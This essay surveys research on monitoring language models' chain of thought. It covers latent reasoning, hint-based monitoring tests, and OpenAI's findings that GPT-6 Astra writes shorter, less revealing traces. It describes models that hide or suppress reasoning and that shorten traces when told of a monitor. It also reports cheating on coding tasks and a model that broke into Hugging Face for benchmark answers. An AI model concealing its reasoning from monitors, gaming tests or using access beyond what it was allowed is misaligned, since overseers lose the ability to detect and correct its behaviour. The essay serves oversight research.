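Latent reasoning takes the steps out of the text but keeps the extra passes. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two methods. Coconut replaces stretches of the written trace with "latent thoughts" in stages, and CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into them. A latent thought is the vector that the last layer produces. Instead of choosing a token, the software feeds this vector, or a transformed version of it, back in as the next input:

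hₜ = F(prompt, e₁, …, eₜ), and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ).

F is the network, h is its output at the last position, e are the inputs that stand in for words, and g is the transformation. In the train example, the model would pass on a vector instead of "15:50". This removes the bottleneck assumed by the argument that hard reasoning must pass through text.

### Monitoring reasoning in continuous states

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They tested CODI and SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to turn each latent state back into the written step it replaces. ECQA is a set of common-sense questions.

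| Reasoning | GSM8K accuracy | ECQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

On GSM8K, the latent methods kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from written reasoning, so the latent states evidently do some of the computation otherwise done in written steps. On ECQA, the model did best with no reasoning.

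To test monitoring, the team added a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. As in other hint tests, a model counts as relying on the hint only if it switches to the hinted answer. A wrong hint would make the test trivial, because the model would rarely reach that answer alone and a monitor could assume reliance whenever the model gave it. The original models relied on the hint at very different rates, and some never did, so the team first trained them all to use it.

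The most consistent monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer, which worked for all the reasoning modes. Monitors that read written traces matched it on mathematics, where reliance on the note often produces a mismatch between the trace and the answer. In the train example, a trace whose sum comes to 16:15, followed by the answer 16:25, reveals that reliance. Such mismatches are less common on common-sense questions, because many different arguments can support the same answer. A monitor trained on text decoded from the latent states matched the probe on mathematics but not on common-sense questions.

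Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. That is encouraging for latent reasoning, but the probe learned from labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for has no such examples, but anyone can read a written trace and look for surprises. The models were also tiny and reasoned for only a few steps. Monitoring remained effective on unfamiliar mathematics questions but got worse on unfamiliar common-sense questions.

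### Reasoning that returns in the answer

Reasoning that disappears from the trace may appear elsewhere in the text. Koh and colleagues found this after forced stops, and *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can also cause it. The paper studies Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a no-think mode that works much like NoThinking, but with an empty trace.

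The team trained three of these models in no-think mode on mathematics problems, using GRPO and rewarding only correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The model had begun to reason in its answers much as it does in thinking mode, where it scores 74% with far longer text.

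Two experiments suggest that the gain came largely from this revived behaviour. In one, the researchers multiplied the change that training had made to the weights. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, compared with 74% in thinking mode. When they tripled the change, about half of the responses also contained the marker that ends a trace, even though no trace was open. The untrained model had never written this marker in 1,260 no-think responses.

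The other experiment swapped parts of the activations between the trained and the original model as both processed the same tokens. The researchers found eight directions at each layer that separate thinking from no-think mode, and swapped only the component along those directions.

| Model that writes the answer | Unchanged | With the other model's component |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 41.1% | 24.4% |
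| Original | 18.9% | 30.0% |

The exchange removed 75% of the gain when made one way and transferred 50% of it when made the other way. Swapping the eight directions along which activations vary most had much smaller effects, 22% and 25%. As the original model's accuracy rose, its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 4,500, so the added component made it write more and did not only improve its unwritten reasoning.

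When Zhu and colleagues trained the model for a single GRPO step, its activations moved towards thinking mode, even though the reward did not explicitly target reflection. Among answers to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking mode slightly more than the wrong ones, and GRPO reinforces whatever the correct ones have in common. When the researchers shuffled the rewards within each group before the step, the activations moved slightly away from thinking mode.

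No length penalty was involved. A penalty on the whole response would work against this growth in length, but one that counts only the tokens between the trace markers would not. The rise in the no-think score from 17% to 43% could be mistaken for a gain in no-CoT capability, but the model was writing nearly three times as much.

### Measuring the effect of length training

A direct test of whether length training moves reasoning into the forward passes would measure what the model can do without a chain of thought, before and after the training. Chained lookups are a good place to start because the number of dependent steps is known. Suppose length training cuts the trace for the 12 managers from three names to one, leaving gaps of six levels, and the answers stay correct. The researcher then measures how many levels each version of the model can cover without writing anything.

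| Levels covered without writing, before | After | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | The model could always skip the other names and wrote them out of habit |
| 3 | 6 | Training increased what the forward passes can do |
| 3 | 3 | The work takes place somewhere the test misses, for example in other words of the trace |

The first two outcomes have the same accuracy, trace length and coverage, but they call for different responses. If writing the names was a habit, a developer can restore them by rewarding fuller traces. If training has improved the model's ability to reason without writing the steps down, that ability will probably remain even after the names return.

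Testing a model trained to be brief without a chain of thought (no-CoT) requires a comparison version trained for the same number of steps on accuracy alone, because ordinary reinforcement learning may also change no-CoT capability. The output has to be limited to the answer, or reasoning will appear in it, as it did with Qwen3. Both versions should also get some practice at answering immediately. Otherwise, the model trained to be brief may do better simply because it is more used to giving bare answers, and the researcher would mistake that for a new ability.

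For competition problems, the number of steps isn't known, so the comparison has to use accuracy without a written trace, with filler as a control. A hint test on the same model versions would show whether those that got better at solving problems without a trace are also the ones that stopped mentioning what influenced them.

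## Released models whose written reasoning has shrunk

Outside researchers can't run such a comparison on a commercial model, because they have neither its weights nor a version trained without the length penalty. They rely on what the developer publishes and on tests of the finished model. OpenAI has published detailed results for GPT-6 Astra, which often writes much shorter traces than its predecessor and sometimes none.

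### How OpenAI tests monitorability

The results come mostly from tests that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which used them to study how monitorability changes with thinking time, reinforcement learning and pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, explains the procedure. The model performs a task, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader provides the correct answer. There are three kinds of test.

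- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. The hint test belongs here.
- Process tests use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something measurable in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

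The monitor always sees the model's input. In addition, it sees only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. It is called g-mean² because this product is the square of the two shares' geometric mean. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it leaves none of the others unflagged.

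OpenAI leaves out results that rest on too little data. An outcome-property test must have at least three real cases, and the change made in an intervention test must have a detectable effect in at least 10% of instances. Three cases is a low bar, because missing one of them lowers the detection rate by 33 percentage points.

### Reasoning effort and length penalties

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and the tests of Astra show the same pattern. This pattern does not establish that a length penalty makes a model harder to monitor. Each point on OpenAI's curves represents one model at one effort setting, and lowering the effort leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas a length penalty changes the weights and can therefore change what the model writes at every length.

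Suppose a monitor detects 70% of hint use when a model writes 2,000 tokens at high effort, and 40% when it writes 500 tokens at low effort. The developer then trains the model to write only 500 tokens at high effort. Detection might fall only to 65% if training mainly removes repeated arithmetic, or to 10% if it mainly removes remarks about the hint, although length alone would suggest 40%. In the controlled experiments, too, changes in faithfulness often didn't follow changes in length.

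Even within one model, reasoning effort affects more than the length of the trace. A model that thinks longer may solve the problem itself and stop relying on the hint. The cases where it still relies on the hint may then be those where it discusses the hint in detail, which would be easy to detect in a trace of any length.

Developers could run a smaller model at high effort instead of a larger one at low effort. The smaller model may be as accurate, and it may be easier to monitor because it has to write out more of its reasoning. However, it can cost more to run. If it costs a quarter as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs 2.5 times as much. Developers would also need to test both models, since one model's traces can reveal less than another's even at the same length.

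### What Astra leaves out

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's traces were harder to monitor at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. At medium effort, where Astra writes substantially less than Sol, it scored lower on almost every test.

OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to short traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also leaves its trace empty or nearly empty more often than Sol. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, an empty trace followed by 408 would not show a monitor whether the model multiplied the numbers or copied the colleague's answer.

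To find out whether length explains the whole gap, OpenAI also compared traces of similar length.

| Test | Astra compared with Sol, short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions with missing evidence | No worse, if the trace isn't empty | Gap largely closes |
| ShadeArena, in which the model pursues a hidden side task | Slightly lower | Gap largely closes |
| Impossible coding tasks, which tempt the model to cheat | Lower | Gap largely closes |
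| Destructive actions | Lower | Still lower |
| Health questions that include the patient's opinion | Lower | Still lower |

Two models can be equally easy to monitor at any given trace length and still have very different overall detection rates. Suppose that for both Sol and Astra, a monitor detects 80% of cases from long traces, 40% from short ones and none from empty ones. If Sol's traces are 70% long and 30% short, the monitor detects 68% of cases overall. If Astra's are 30% long, 50% short and 20% empty, it detects 44%. An overseer has to work with the traces a model writes, so Astra's lower rate matters even if length explains the entire difference.

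Some of the difference on the coding tasks comes from wording. Astra often describes a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly describes it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes the difference mostly to the monitor's threshold for treating code as suspicious. But the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may interpret its own style of description more easily.

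Longer traces don't solve the problem found in the health questions that include a patient's opinion. Suppose Astra recommends a treatment in 30% of runs without the opinion and in 60% with it. The opinion has clearly influenced the model, but each trace gives a medical reason that appears independent of it. A monitor that reads one trace at a time can't detect the shift. Some of the compressed Qwen3-4B traces had the same weakness.

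Some of the missing information appears in Astra's final answers, which mention the added information more often than Sol's do on these health questions and on a set of encoded science questions. Monitors that see only actions and outputs therefore do better with Astra, and OpenAI counts these two results as real improvements. It discounts some of the other gains, including one that depends mostly on two cases the monitor missed with Sol. A monitor that sees everything still does worse with Astra at most output lengths, so the fuller answers don't make up for what the traces leave out.

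### Compressed wording

Before the release, the AI Security Institute examined how easily people could read Astra's traces. It found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand the text, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though the Institute expects some of these would make sense to a reader with the right context. The Institute tested only single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that the traces become less readable in later turns of longer tasks.

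Compressed reasoning can still be complete. In one question from the system card, a third of a beam of unstable particles reach a detector when their Lorentz factor, a measure of speed, is about 20, and the task is to find the factor at which two thirds would arrive. In a test with instructions to alternate capital and small letters, Sol reduced the calculation to 20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 54.2. This line contains the whole calculation, but a reader has to know the law of exponential decay to see why it is right. Such a trace would do better on coverage than on legibility.

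Outside testers can't always see the traces they need. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra for deception, had to compare it with GPT-5.5 rather than Sol, because Apollo had no access to Sol's traces. The Institute received summaries of the reasoning through the ordinary user interface, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. An outsider may therefore see no reasoning even when the model has written some.

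### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI concludes that Astra has "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning", the two factors that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes. Necessity has fallen because Astra can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. In the Institute's first estimate, Astra's time horizon in mathematics without a chain of thought was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

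Propensity is harder to explain. For this, OpenAI measured controllability, or how often models follow instructions about their own traces. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. Recalling a name takes little reasoning, so the trace didn't have to be about the question.

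Astra's controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models and is still investigating. OpenAI is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the trace by grading it, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the difference in controllability. It also found that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability, but this is weak evidence of a cause because many other things improved between Sol and Astra.

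Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, has extended this account to the whole decline in monitorability. He attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, and rejects direct pressure on the trace and changes in architecture as explanations. In his talk the year before, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), he said monitoring is possible under two conditions: transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models have difficulty suppressing information even when told to. The results for Astra suggest that both conditions have weakened. The talk also listed four threats to monitoring, which were drift away from readable English, optimisation pressure, indirect effects of optimisation, and reasoning in latent vectors.

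Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", and names three causes. Two match the system card: models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning. The third is that models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to separate the text they grade from the text they leave alone.

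This third cause is a form of indirect pressure. If training rewards a model for brief, tactful messages to its users, the habit could spread to its trace even though no grader reads the trace. OpenAI is confident that it applied no significant direct pressure, but that doesn't rule out indirect pressure. Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable, for example with monitors that read both the trace and the network's activations.

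### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In the week of the release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that improved Astra's performance and may have made its reasoning less transparent. Other reports identified the technique as looping, which runs the same layers repeatedly. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes The Information's report and denies that Astra's reasoning has moved into a hidden layer. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it did not intend this.

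Looping could in theory reduce the need for written reasoning, but Pachocki's estimate of the depth of current models suggests that it adds modest depth at most. A small addition could still matter on tasks just beyond what one forward pass can do. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with a similar model trained without loops.

Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning is "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". She was referring to an earlier incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark. Her concern about the consequences of hidden reasoning applies whether the cause is the architecture or general progress.

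Some outside commentators doubt that greater intelligence explains the whole decline. They point out that the drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest, and that controllability now rises during reinforcement learning. They also note that recent training data may include many discussions of how AI companies monitor traces, and that a model could learn from these what overseers look for. They add that monitorability fell most in tests where the trace could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions.

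The evidence for the last argument has another possible explanation, an innocent one. Deleting a file or accepting a patient's opinion takes less reasoning than solving a difficult problem, so a model that writes only what it needs would also leave out the most in these tests. A test could pair each harmful action with a harmless one that takes the same number of steps. If Astra wrote equally little about both, task difficulty would be the better explanation.

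### What comparing two models can establish

The comparison shows that Astra is harder to monitor through its trace than Sol, and that shorter traces account for much of the difference. It doesn't show why Astra's traces are shorter. The two models differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning and apparently architecture, any of which could shorten a trace, as could a length penalty.

Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, so something in that stage probably contributed. But that stage makes a model more capable, rewards it for its messages and may also reward brevity. Testing versions saved during training would show when the traces became shorter, but isolating the cause would require a second training run with one of these factors removed.

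Test conditions may also affect length. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that just telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its trace disproportionately. If the model sometimes infers, without being told, that it may be monitored, its traces in tests may differ from those in ordinary use.

Less informative traces also make other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitor relies partly on the trace, this count is weaker evidence that Astra behaves better, because the monitor may miss a larger share of its misbehaviour. For example, if Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught 40, flags would fall by half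 but misbehaviour by only a fifth. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests that check its actions directly.

### What developers disclose about rewards for brevity

The section on training in Astra's system card doesn't give the reward or describe how length affects it, so we can't tell from it whether a length penalty contributed to the shorter reasoning. It describes in general terms how reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

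OpenAI's statements about the cause don't settle the question either. A length penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so a developer could use one and still report that it does not grade the trace's content. Similarly, a developer that penalises length to save money may not intend the model to leave out evidence. The statements are equally compatible with a reward that ignores length.

Other developers have published enough to answer the question for particular models. Moonshot AI gave the formula for the length reward in Kimi k1.5, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a penalty on words such as "wait". DeepSeek reported that the reward for R1-Zero had no length term, which rules out a length penalty as the cause of any feature of that model's traces.

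Outsiders would need more than the formula for a length penalty, because the same penalty can have very different effects at different strengths. They would also need to know how strong it was, when in training the developer applied it, and whether it counted the whole response or only the reasoning trace. Monitorability scores from just before and just after that stage would be the most useful addition, and a developer could publish them without releasing the model's weights or training data.

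### The wider trend

Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, and 凤凰网 reports Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than earlier Gemini versions. The decline is therefore less likely to come entirely from something peculiar to Astra. But the two companies may use similar training methods, so the common cause could be a shared method as easily as greater capability.

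The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless developers intervened. It then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing new models before release. Taylor and colleagues found that many of these properties had weakened, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents their findings alongside others' reports.

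This finding describes what models can do but doesn't identify a cause. In September, the Institute tested Astra for abilities that could help a model avoid detection, and it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

According to 凤凰网, the Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. OpenAI is investigating whether it can undo the rise in controllability in future training runs and train models to write more revealing traces. It has also committed to a limit on how far monitoring may deteriorate, which it will not exceed without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.
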